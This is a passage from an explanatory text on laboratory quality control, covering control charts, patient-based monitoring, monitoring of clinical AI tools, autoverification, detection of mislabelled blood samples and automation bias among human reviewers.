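The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up deviations from the mean. One sum looks for upward shifts and another for downward ones:

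*S*⁺ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁺ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − μ − *k*)

*S*⁻ᵢ = max(0, *S*⁻ᵢ₋₁ − *x*ᵢ + μ − *k*)

The allowance *k* is usually half an SD, and the chart signals an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold *h*, often 4 or 5 SD. While the process is stable, the allowance makes each sum fall by half an SD per point on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of 1 SD, the upper sum rises by half an SD per point, so it takes about ten points to reach a threshold of 5 SD, compared with 44 points for a 3-SD chart to detect the shift. By a standard approximation, false alarms occur about once in 470 points, so the faster detection does not come from limits that are easier to exceed.

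Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* works through an example with 16 results, given in SDs from the mean. These are the last four:

| Point | Result | EWMA (limit 1.13) | Upper CUSUM (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.6 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 0.7 | 0.82 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.89 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 5.1 |

Both charts give an alarm at point 16. None of the 16 results is beyond 3 SD, and none of the five Westgard rules in the table above would have rejected a run. Point 13 would have given only a 2-SD warning.

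A 3-SD limit usually detects a sudden large error sooner than an EWMA or CUSUM chart. After a 4-SD jump, the 3-SD limit gives an alarm on the first point 84% of the time, while the EWMA reaches only about 1.0 and the CUSUM about 3.5, so both usually need a second point. Using one of these charts together with a 3-SD limit is therefore sensible. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, clinical laboratories rarely used EWMA or CUSUM charts. Habit and software are the likely reasons, since the calculations are easy.

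### Charting the patients' own results

A laboratory may release hundreds of results between one control sample and the next, and the manufactured material in these samples does not always react to a faulty reagent as human blood does. Patient-based quality control avoids both problems by charting patients' results.

The simplest version is a moving average of recent patients' results. Suppose patients' glucose values have a mean of 6.0 mmol/L and an SD of 2.0. An 8% bias raises the mean by 0.48. The average of 50 patients has an SD of 0.28, so the shift is only 1.7 SD. With 200 patients, the SD falls to 0.14 and the shift is 3.4 SD, which a chart will usually detect. Patients differ so much from one another that it takes about 200 of them to detect the bias as well as one control sample would. A busy analyser, though, may test 200 patients before the next control is due.

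A person's creatinine, a waste product that doctors use to judge kidney function, varies much less over time than it does between people. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues, in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, used this at Gazi University's hospital in Turkey, which reports about 1,400 creatinine results a day. Their method starts from the delta check, a comparison of a patient's new result with the previous one. The limit for a plausible change is

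√2 × 2.58 × √(analytical variation² + variation within a person²)

With 2.5% for the analysers and 4.7% for a healthy person, this comes to 19%. A rise of more than 19% scores +1, a fall of more than 19% scores −1, and anything else scores 0. The program adds up the scores of the last 20 patients who had an earlier result and converts the sum to a percentage. It gives an alarm if this percentage is above +35% or below −30% three times in a row.

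The team then took a week of real results and raised or lowered them by 15%. A 15% error is too small to fail a delta check by itself. But a patient whose creatinine had really risen by 5% now seemed to have a rise of almost 21%, so many more checks failed, nearly all in the same direction. The median number of patients affected before the alarm was 34 for upward errors and 29 for downward errors. The median time to the alarm was 18 minutes, much less than most laboratories leave between controls.

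The method detected 96% of the added errors, but it also gave alarms in 8 of 55 batches with no added error, or about one false alarm a day. The team chose the limits that worked best on the same week of data, so performance in another week could be worse. A short simulation would also not show what happens when an error goes undetected for weeks. More and more patients will have a previous result containing the same error, so their delta checks will pass and the chart will return to normal.

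Machine learning is used because patients' samples do not arrive in random order. The first samples of the morning come mostly from hospital wards, where results are often higher, so a moving average can falsely indicate an analyser fault. *Next-Generation Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Models*, by Duan, Zhang and colleagues, reviews ways of correcting for this. One is to predict each result from the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and type of care, then chart the difference between the actual and predicted values. With an ordinary regression, this method cut the average number of patients affected before an error was detected by nearly 50% for several tests.

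Newer versions replace the regression with a neural network or another trained model. Duan and colleagues describe several as improvements but give no patient counts for them, so it isn't clear how much machine learning adds to the simpler correction. Readers also can't compare these methods directly with the counts of 34 and 29 patients at Gazi, because the count depends on the test and the size of the error.

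Almost all such figures come from simulated errors, usually a fixed shift that starts abruptly. Researchers simulate errors because nobody has a large set of real ones with known start times. Some real errors go undetected, and others end up in data that the laboratory believes to be clean. Duan and colleagues warn that relying on simulated errors is a particular problem for trained models. An ordinary moving average will eventually cross its limit during a slow drift, but a model that has learned to recognise sudden jumps may not respond to the drift at all. Other models also use a patient's related tests. The simulations change only one test at a time, but a real fault, such as a worn lamp, may affect several.

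### What to plot for an AI tool

An AI tool often has no equivalent of a control sample with a known value, such as 5.00. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) distinguishes between monitoring with correct answers, which allows a laboratory to chart accuracy, and monitoring without them. Without correct answers, a laboratory can chart the tool's confidence or how often it reports each class, but either chart can miss some errors.

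| Plot | A change may mean | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each class | A new stain or different patients | Mistakes that cancel in the totals |
| Confidence scores | More borderline samples | Confident mistakes |
| Input features | Missing data, new units or a new instrument | A change in which answer is correct for the same input |
| Override rate | More errors, or less careful reviewers | Errors that reviewers accept |
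| Accuracy on a fixed set of cases | Altered software | Problems in new samples |

The Mayo Clinic has monitored Control Tower, its model for predicting which hospital patients will need palliative care, in this way. The model uses 126 features, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and runs about 80,000 times a day. The clinic's team compares the last two weeks of predictions and features with the training data, as Faust, Wilson and colleagues describe in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. A team member checks the charts every Monday and Thursday, which takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong.

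On one chart the team noticed a gradual fall in troponin tests, which doctors order when they suspect heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that was not in the training data, so the model was missing the results. The team linked the new code to the old feature. This fault would have been hard to find by reviewing a single patient's score, since it is ordinary for a patient not to have a troponin test.

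A long history helps because a gradual fall may not show within two weeks, so the team plots each feature back to the day the model went into use. Features with statistically significant drift turn red. With 126 features and a 5% significance level, about six could turn red by chance, so the team looks first at those that matter most to the model's predictions.

### Tests on medical images

Images are harder to chart than laboratory values because a picture has no single number to plot. Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, tried simple statistics such as average brightness and contrast, but these could not even separate chest X-rays from other medical images. The team, most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, then used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers.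 They measured how closely the list pointed in the same direction as the average for normal images:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. A low value means the image is unlike the ones the tool is supposed to receive.

One test used horizontal CT slices of the body as the correct images and slices in other directions as the wrong ones. A 3-SD limit on single images caught 98% of the wrong ones but also rejected 15% of the correct ones. If one image in 100 were wrong each day, the limit would raise about 15 false alarms for each real one.

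Charting the daily average worked better. The team simulated 60 days with 100 images each, in which up to 1% of the images were wrong for the first 30 days and 3–5% after that. The 3-SD chart gave a single alarm on day 37 and then returned to normal, so a busy laboratory might well have dismissed it. A CUSUM gave an alarm two days after the change and remained in alarm. A few bad images among 100 barely move the daily average, but the CUSUM adds up these small differences over successive days.

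When the share of wrong images rose to 2–4% in a similar test on chest X-rays, the CUSUM detected the change after one day. It also responded quickly when children's X-rays began to appear among those of adults, but in that test it had already given several false alarms before the change, partly because a 17-year-old's chest looks much like an adult's.

These are good results, but the test was fairly easy. All the changes were simulated and abrupt, and most of the wrong images were obviously different, such as an ultrasound scan among chest X-rays. The test does not show whether the method would detect a subtler change, such as a new stain that slightly shifts the colour of every cell. For the CT scans, the network also needed examples of the wrong images during training, and a version trained without them caught only about 1%. The network did not need such examples for chest X-rays, but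 a laboratory cannot know in advance whether its own images will resemble the CT scans or the X-rays in this respect.

### Fixed cases and a lung-cancer model

A laboratory can also run the same stored cases through an AI tool every day and chart the results. If the model is locked and always gives the same output for the same input, the SD is zero and a single changed answer is an alarm. The cause must be in the software, the settings or the data connection.

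Omnicuris, a medical education site, summarises a proposal of this kind by van Rossum and colleagues, published in *Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine* in June 2026. It concerns mSTOP, a model that predicts which patients with a common form of lung cancer will not respond to immunotherapy. Under the proposal, the hospital sets up scenarios from the original validation study, runs them through the live system automatically, and compares several inputs and outputs with the expected values. Checking several values can expose a fault that leaves the final prediction unchanged in most cases.

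An error could be serious because doctors may stop a treatment based on the result. *Tumour markers in lung cancer*, by van Delft, Schuurbiers and colleagues, describes a related test, STOP, that uses substances in the blood to identify patients without lasting benefit as early as six weeks into treatment. If a software update swapped two of these substances, the scenarios should reveal the error the same day, whereas patients' outcomes would take months to reveal it.

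This is still a proposal, and Omnicuris's account gives no figures for detection or false alarms. Like stored photographs of blood cells, the scenarios do not test the measurement itself, so the laboratory still needs ordinary control samples for the analyser and a chart of the data the model receives from real patients.

A simple match is not enough for language models, because their answers vary from run to run anyway. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4, an older model, answered a set of radiology questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that was probably ordinary variation between runs, and some may have come from changes by the developer. A laboratory can separate the two by running the cases several times at the start to get a mean and an SD for the number correct.

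### The override-rate chart

Where people review an AI tool's output, the laboratory already has a useful number: the override rate, or share of outputs that reviewers change. The limits for a proportion *p* among *n* items are

*p* ± 3 √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ]

Suppose technologists normally reclassify 2% of the 100 cells on each slide, which fits a laboratory where staff change only a few. The SD is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or 1.4%, so the upper limit, three SDs above the 2% average, is about 6%. In the stain case, about 40% of the cells needed relabelling, so the first slide that a technologist fully corrected would have set off an alarm.

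A chart for each slide will also give false alarms. At a true rate of 2%, chance alone produces seven or more corrections on about one slide in 240. A slide from one patient with unusual blood can also need 20 corrections on a day when the software is working normally. Combining a day's slides reduces both problems. For 50 slides, or 5,000 cells, the formula gives limits of 1.4% and 2.6%. These are probably too narrow, because cells from one patient are not independent, so calculating the SD from the daily rates is safer.

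The lower limit matters just as much. For a single slide it would be below zero, so even a week without corrections would not fall below it. The laboratory has to combine at least 442 cells before a 3-SD lower limit rises above zero. A correction rate below that limit could mean the software has improved. If nobody has changed the software, it more likely means reviewers have stopped checking its results.

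The override rate cannot settle this by itself, because it combines two things:

override rate ≈ tool's error rate × share of its errors that reviewers correct

If the tool mislabels 2% of cells and reviewers correct every error, the correction rate is 2%. If a new stain doubles the errors to 4% and tired reviewers correct only half of them, the correction rate is still 2%. The chart stays flat even though the share of wrong labels in the final results has risen from zero to 2%.

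To separate the two, the laboratory needs cases with known answers. It can add stored slides with deliberately altered labels to the reviewers' practice work and count how many of the errors they correct. It can also have a second person relabel a random sample of cells without seeing the software's labels. This measures the tool's error rate directly but takes expert time. Charting how long reviewers spend on each slide takes less work. If the override rate and the time per slide fall together, the laboratory has reason to investigate, although a faster screen could produce the same pattern.

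### Late answers and changing patients

Ideally, laboratory staff would plot the tool's accuracy on new patients, but the correct answers may arrive late or not at all. Checking a model that predicts lasting benefit from a cancer drug takes months of follow-up, so the chart may show how accurate the tool was six months ago.

Having experts label a sample of new cases every week is faster, but small samples are not very sensitive. Suppose a tool is normally wrong in 4% of cases and experts check 50 a week. The chart's upper limit is about 12%, so seven errors in a week trigger an alarm. If the error rate doubles to 8%, the chance of seven or more errors in a week is only 10%, and an alarm takes about ten weeks on average. A CUSUM chart of the weekly counts would help, as would checking more of the cases where errors are most likely.

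Laboratories can chart inputs and outputs without knowing the correct answers, but the charts react to changes in patients, such as new samples from an allergy clinic, as well as to faults. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a change in the data separately from a loss of accuracy. The laboratory tests for a change in the data to decide when to investigate. It then uses labelled cases to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Like Westgard's medically important error, this tolerance keeps staff from pursuing differences that are real but harmless.

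Even an accuracy chart can mislead when the mix of patients changes. Suppose a model is right for 98% of outpatients and 90% of ward patients. If the share of ward patients rises from 20% to 50%, its overall accuracy falls from 96.4% to 94%, although its accuracy for each group hasn't changed. A growing share of easy cases can also hide a decline on the hard ones. Separate charts for the main groups of patients avoid both mistakes, but each has fewer points.

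More charts also mean more false alarms. A laboratory that plots five quantities a day for each of ten tools, all with 3-SD limits, should expect a false alarm about once a week. Staff can manage this if a named person handles each alarm and begins with a set step, such as rerunning a few retained samples. With 2-SD limits, the laboratory should expect two or three false alarms a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

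Too little monitoring is currently more common than too much. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration. A hospital that buys a tool without such a plan has to set up its own control charts, preferably in the first weeks of use, while the validation results are recent enough to show that the baseline is sound.

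## Reviewing single results

A control chart detects changes that affect many samples. If a nurse puts one patient's label on another patient's tube, the averages hardly move and the chart gives no alarm. To catch that error, a laboratory has to check each result separately. Hospitals produce too many results for people to read them all, so software selects which ones a person reviews.

### The filters before release

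Autoverification usually applies a series of filters to each result and releases it without human review only if it passes every one. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the filters that Peking Union Medical College Hospital uses for thyroid tests, which measure thyroid hormones and TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid gland.

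| Filter | Holds a result when | Share of holds |
|---|---|---|
| Limit range | The value is outside the middle 99% of earlier patients' results (for TSH, 0.151 to 8.456 μIU/mL) | 70.0% |
| Delta check | The value differs too much from the patient's last result, if that is no more than 60 days old | 26.0% |
| Instrument flags and control samples | The analyser reports a clot, a bubble or too little blood, or a control sample has failed | 3.6% |
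| Logical rules | The hormones form a combination that the body seldom produces | 0.4% |

The system released 75% of 57,488 samples in its first three months. The team then found that the limits for three hormones were holding back too many harmless results, and loosening them raised the share released to 78%. The median time to a result fell from 122 minutes to 89. Two authors work for Siemens Healthineers, which supplied the analysers and the software.

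Most holds come from the limit range, and Çinpolat also found that limits were the most common reason, followed by delta checks. The limit range picks out unusual results, which are often correct. For example, it will hold results from a patient with severe thyroid disease every time, even when they are correct. It will also miss a swapped tube if the blood came from a healthy person.

In *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics of the Croatian Society*, Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues (2025) say that software should never release a critical value by itself, because somebody has to tell the doctor at once. It should also hold any result that lacks the patient's age or sex. Before use, the laboratory should test every limit with invented results just below it, exactly on it and just above it. Staff also need a way to stop the software immediately if it releases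 results as soon as they are ready.

### Delta checks

The Beijing team's delta check uses the same formula as the creatinine chart at Gazi University's hospital, but with 1.96 in place of 2.58. For TSH, the analyser's variation is 7.1% and a person's own variation is 21.2%, so the limit is

√2 × 1.96 × √(7.1² + 21.2²) = 62%

A patient whose TSH was 2.0 last month can have any value from about 0.8 to 3.2 today without failing the check against the previous result. Many other patients have a TSH in that range, so the check would miss many swapped tubes. The limit for free T4, one of the thyroid hormones, is much tighter at 29%.

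How well a delta check detects a swap depends on how different people are from each other. Rimac and colleagues recommend choosing tests by their index of individuality:

index of individuality = variation within a person / variation between people

Creatinine has an index of 0.27, because each person's level stays fairly constant while levels differ a lot between people. Potassium has an index of 0.74, because levels are so similar between people that a stranger's result usually looks like the patient's own. Rimac and colleagues put the cutoff at about 0.6.

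Laboratories can also set the limits from their own records. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, took the changes between patients' consecutive results for 19 tests and set the limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles. This method is simple, but one ordinary change in ten falls outside the limits. A panel of several tests will be flagged even more often, and nearly all of these flags will be false alarms.

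A delta check also needs an earlier result, so it cannot be used for new patients. In Beijing, it also did not apply to the 38% of repeat patients who came back after more than 60 days.

### Letting a model choose what to hold

A trained model can weigh all these signals together instead of applying them one by one. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) describes a test of this approach at a Thai hospital whose analyser attaches flags such as "Blasts?" and "PLT Clumps?" to doubtful blood counts. The model estimates the probability that each count needs review, and the laboratory holds the count if that probability exceeds a threshold it has chosen. The researchers compared two thresholds with the hospital's fixed rules on 12,641 counts, of which about 3,900 needed review. The figures below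 are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Released but needed review | Held unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 430 | 4,760 |
| Model set to catch 95% | 190 | 1,620 |
| Model set to catch 97.5% | 100 | 2,710 |

The model was better than the rules in both columns. Moving to the stricter setting caught about 100 more bad counts but also caused 1,100 more unnecessary holds, or about 11 extra reviews for each additional bad count caught. Whether the extra reviews are justified depends on how much a missed bad count can harm a patient. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad therefore want studies to report wrong releases and unnecessary holds separately, since a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

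The model relied most heavily on the analyser's own flags, so if the analyser fails to flag an abnormal cell, the model may well pass the count too.

### Auditing the results that nobody read

Filters leave a large pile of released results that nobody has looked at. To estimate how many of them are wrong, a laboratory can draw some at random and have a specialist review them. If a share *p* of the released results is wrong, the chance that *n* audited results include at least one error is

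1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of results are wrong, an audit of 100 results has a 63% chance of catching at least one error, and an audit of 300 has a 95% chance. The rule of three reverses this calculation to estimate an upper limit on the error rate when an audit finds no errors.

Before the Beijing system went into routine use, two senior technologists audited 151 of 4,540 released results and found no errors. By the rule of three, an error rate of up to 2% is compatible with this result. At that rate, about 860 of the 43,000 samples released over the next three months would have contained an error. The real number is probably much lower, but an audit of 151 results is too small to confirm that.

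The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only half of them, the chance of catching at least one in an audit of 300 falls from 95% to 78%. To find a bias like the glucose analyser's, the auditor has to measure the sample again by another method.

Audits are of little use for finding very rare errors. If 3 results in 10,000 are wrong, an audit of 300 results has only a 9% chance of finding one, and it would take an audit of about 10,000 to have a 95% chance. Blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name may be about that rare.

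### Staff and models on mislabelled blood

Labelling a blood sample with the wrong patient's name can lead to the wrong drug dose or a transfusion of incompatible blood. The mistake is hard to notice because the analyser still measures the blood correctly. Chris Farrell, who directs chemical pathology at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney, ran a series of experiments on whether people or models are better at detecting it.

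In *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), Farrell compared how well laboratory staff and eight models detected simulated labelling errors. A computer paired patients' current and previous results for electrolytes, urea and creatinine, taken no more than a week apart, and in half the cases replaced the current set with another patient's. Farrell trained the models on 127,256 pairs and had staff judge 500 others. Staff were right 77.8% of the time and the best model, a neural network, 92.1%. Even a simple decision tree, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, reached 86.5%. PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review* summarises a similar study of blood counts, in which models again did better than staff.

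Farrell then tested the arrangement that many laboratories would choose, in which a person decides with advice from a model. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), staff saw the model's prediction and the underlying results for 510 cases.

| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff supervising the model | 81.2% | 73.7% | 88.6% |
| Same model alone | 92.5% | 90.6% | 94.5% |

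Supervision made the result worse on every measure. If 255 of the cases were errors, the model missed about 24 of them alone and about 67 with supervision. False alarms rose from about 14 to about 29.

Farrell also tested whether this happened because staff could not see why the model had reached its answer. In *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), half the volunteers got explanations along with the predictions. They agreed with the model 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two groups were equally accurate.

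These agreement rates allow a rough estimate of what staff did with the advice. Each case has only two possible answers, so when a person and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. If staff in the 510-case experiment also disagreed with the model about 18% of the time, the gap in accuracy means that the model was right in roughly four disagreements out of five. Staff would have corrected nearly half of the model's mistakes but spoiled about one in six of its correct answers. So they did know something that the model had missed, but they could not tell when to rely on it. (Why people follow or reject advice is a question of psychology, which the next section takes up.)

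### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Both accuracies in the table are almost exactly the mean of sensitivity and specificity. This happens only when about half the cases are errors, because

accuracy = *f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × specificity

where *f* is the share of cases that are errors. Solving for *f* gives 0.50 for the supervised model and 0.51 for the model alone, which fits the 50% that Farrell simulated.

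Real mislabelling is far less common. In *A machine learning model for the routine detection of wrong blood* (2023), a Clinical Chemistry podcast interview, Farrell puts it at about 0.03% of samples. Brendan Graham of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gives nearly the same figure, 1 in 3,500, in Clinical Chemistry's *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025). But *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* (2024) suggests a rate ten times as high. It compared the blood types of samples labelled with the same patient's name and found 3.17 mismatches per 1,000, in addition to the 1.15 per 1,000 that the laboratory had already identified as mislabelled. The true rate could be higher, because two people often share a blood type and the comparison misses mislabelling in those cases.

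The frequency determines how many flags are true:

share of flags that are true = *f* × sensitivity / [*f* × sensitivity + (1 − *f*) × (1 − specificity)]

The next table applies this to Farrell's two arrangements and to a stronger model, with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%.

| | Half of samples mislabelled | 3.17 per 1,000 | 0.3 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff supervising the model | 87% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
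| Same model alone | 94% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| Model with 99% sensitivity and specificity | 99% | 24% | 3% |

At Farrell's frequency, 100,000 samples contain 30 errors. The model from the experiment would flag 27 of them, along with about 5,500 correctly labelled samples. No laboratory could investigate that many. Graham's clinical colleagues said they would act on an alert only if about 20% of alerts were true.

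The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about daily work than its figures make it appear. In the test, the volunteers called 11% of correct samples mislabelled. Staff who see only a handful of these errors a year would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors. The volunteers also had only the numbers that the model had used. In a real laboratory, they could get information the model lacks by phoning the ward or testing the blood type.

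Flags can be much more likely to be correct in research data, because mix-ups are more common there. *Identification and correction of sample mix-ups in expression genetic data* (2014) found that 18% of the DNA samples in one mouse study were mixed up, and cites a survey of public datasets with an overall rate of 3%. With the 99% model, about 96% of flags would be correct at the mouse study's rate and 75% at the survey's. Correcting the labels can also make the link between genes and their activity look stronger than it is, because the researchers matched each DNA sample to the animal whose gene activity it predicted best.

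### Twenty-two weeks in a working laboratory

In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection of Wrong Blood* (2023), Farrell's team ran a model for blood counts for 22 weeks on 38,187 results that had already passed the hospital's usual checks. To deal with the false alarms, the team followed up only the five samples each week with the highest probability of being mislabelled. They compared each sample's blood group and other red-cell markers with those of the patient's earlier sample.

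Of the 110 flagged samples, 12 were mislabelled, so 10.9% of the flags were correct. According to Farrell, that was six times the rate at which the standard procedures found such errors. The 12 errors alone make up 0.03% of all the results in the study, and there were surely others among the 38,077 that nobody tested, so Farrell's estimate of how often such errors occur is probably too low.

A weekly list comes too late for patients whose results have already gone out, so the team also proposed fixed thresholds for immediate use. The stricter one would flag only 4 samples in 10,000, or about 15 of the study's samples, and about nine of those flags (60%) would be correct. With so few samples, the real share could easily be anywhere from a third to more than four-fifths. The team also seems to have chosen the threshold using the same data that gave the 60%. Farrell said in the interview that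 the thresholds needed more data.

A strict threshold also lets more errors through. In *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts*, Maucione, McLamb and colleagues (2026) built models to find blood counts that were too low because fluid from a drip had diluted the sample. They set the threshold so that 81% of flags were correct, but the models caught only 35–40% of the contaminated samples. Over a year at two US institutions, the models flagged about 2% of the inpatient counts they could assess, all of which had gone into patients' records without a comment. Allowing for missed cases, the real share of contaminated counts is probably 4–5%. The models compare each count with the patient's previous and next counts, so they can measure how common contamination is but cannot stop a wrong result from going out.

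### Do the models work elsewhere?

Farrell's model was developed and tested at the same hospital, so it was unclear whether it would work elsewhere. Later studies have partly answered this question. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe work by Seok and colleagues, who trained models on 397,751 tumour-marker results and tested them on 215,339 from three other laboratories. The models did better than ordinary delta checks, but the improvement varied by marker and laboratory.

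Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for accurate detection*, used both real and simulated mislabelled samples. Their model kept a sensitivity of at least 90% and a specificity of 98–99% in two external groups of patients. They call these groups more realistic because only 5% of the samples were mislabelled, but that is still more than ten times the higher estimate of the real frequency, 3.17 per 1,000. At that estimate, about 13–22% of the samples the model flagged would be mislabelled, so it might just meet the 20% that Graham's colleagues asked for. At Farrell's lower frequency, 1–3% of flagged samples would be mislabelled.

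Graham's team in Philadelphia adapted the method to children and tested it at a realistic error rate. Between 1% and 75% of flags were correct, depending on the threshold. To check that the model was detecting real errors, the team ran it on old data from before and after the hospital had nurses start scanning a barcode on the patient and on the tube, which is known to reduce mislabelling. The rate of predicted errors was clearly lower after the change. A model that reacted only to sick patients should have found as many "errors" as before, so the drop suggests that the model was detecting some real errors, although it does not prove that any one flag was right.

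### Full review, referral or autonomy

A laboratory can have staff review every output or only the uncertain ones, or it can let the software act alone. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues propose that the AI decide some cases alone and support staff on the rest.

Full review makes most sense when the reviewer can get information the tool lacks and has time to do so. A pathologist reading a prostate biopsy, for example, can order another stain or check the patient's history. With the swapped blood results, staff had only the same numbers as the model, and models are good at comparing many numbers at once.

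Referring low-confidence results to a reviewer works well when most cases are easy and people are better than the tool at the hard ones. Suppose the tool's probabilities are accurate, so it is right in 60% of the cases where it reports 0.60. A reviewer who gets 75% of those cases right will improve the results. The same reviewer would make the results worse in cases where the tool is right 95% of the time, even if the reviewer got 90% of those right. A laboratory can find the right confidence cut-off for referral by having staff judge samples with known answers at each confidence level, without seeing the tool's output.

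Protein electrophoresis separates the proteins in blood into bands. Among other uses, it can find M-protein, an abnormal antibody that can indicate bone-marrow cancer. The test is a good candidate for selective review, and Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest that AI could handle the clear patterns and pass the uncertain ones to specialists. They cite a model by Elfert and colleagues that was right on 99.1% of 1,000 test samples. The other published figures imply that 69 of those samples contained M-protein and that the model missed seven. A laboratory that reviewed only the positive outputs would miss all seven. Also reviewing negatives with low confidence scores would catch some of them, but not any that the model scored with high confidence.

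Confident errors can escape review because the confidence comes from the same data and model as the answer. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, plotted the sample swaps that their model had missed. Most lay in the middle of the correctly labelled samples, probably because the two patients had very similar blood results. The measurements contained no sign of a swap that could have lowered the model's confidence. A change in the samples can also cause confident errors, for instance if a new stain makes neutrophils look like typical eosinophils.

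Autonomy works best when the task is a calculation, the volume is large and a wrong decision is easy to correct. Farrell recommends it for flagging mislabelled blood samples, where a false flag leads to a blood-group test. Releasing results automatically is riskier because a wrong result may directly affect treatment. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a verification system by Zhu and colleagues that passed 88% of reports, with a false-negative rate of 0.62%. That rate may be acceptable for routine chemistry, but the errors add up over thousands of reports a day.

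When software acts alone on high-confidence results, the laboratory needs to audit a random sample of them. Suppose a tool gets 400 of 10,000 results wrong, and the 1,000 results with the lowest confidence contain 240 of the errors. If reviewers check only those 1,000 and catch every error, 160 errors will remain among the other 9,000. A random audit of 300 of the 9,000 would include at least one of these errors more than 99% of the time, and about five on average. That is enough to reveal the problem, and if the errors found are all of the same kind, they also suggest where to look for the rest.

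## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs

The staff who supervised Farrell's model for detecting mislabelled blood samples let through roughly half of its mistakes, although they could see all the data the model had used. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It leads to errors of commission, in which a reviewer accepts a wrong output, such as a neutrophil that the software has labelled an eosinophil. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a reviewer misses a problem, such as clumped platelets on a slide, because the software did not flag it.

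A reviewer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone, so an accepted error is not always a sign of bias. To measure the software's effect, researchers have to know what the reviewer would have decided without it.

### Anchoring and the weight of advice

A reviewer can also be influenced by an output without accepting it. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives, so that the final answer stays close to it. Researchers measure the pull of advice with a ratio:

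weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's first estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final answer. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, the software estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved halfway towards the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. Direct DNA sequencing needs about 25% tumour cells to work reliably. If the true share is 18%, the pathologist would have correctly withheld the sample from sequencing at the first estimate of 20%, but sends it at 30%, and the test may miss a mutation.

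A weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway towards advice, can be reasonable because averaging two independent, equally good estimates cancels part of the error in each. People usually move only about 30% of the way, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). The weight becomes a problem when it stays high for bad advice.

### Twenty-eight pathology experts

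Rosbach and colleagues tested this on the tumour-cell task. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one other pathology staff member, and just over half had more than 15 years of experience. Each participant estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 image patches without AI, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. Half of the judgements in each round had a ten-second time limit. The AI was a real model the team had trained on one of the three image collections in the test. It was very accurate on about half of the patches but made large errors on many others, mostly because the collections differed.

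The AI made the experts more accurate overall. Without the countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2.

The results were less favourable at the 25% threshold, where experts switched to the AI's side in 67 of the 560 assisted judgements. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The study's 7% rate of automation bias is those 38 harmful switches as a share of all 560 judgements. Average error can fall even when such switches do net harm. For example, moving an estimate from 80% to 60% when the truth is 55% reduces the average error, but both estimates are above the 25% threshold.

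Nobody in the experiment judged the patches twice without the AI. Experts often disagree with their own earlier judgments, as the bone-marrow examiners did after a week, so some of the 38 switches, and some of the 29 helpful ones, would probably have happened anyway.

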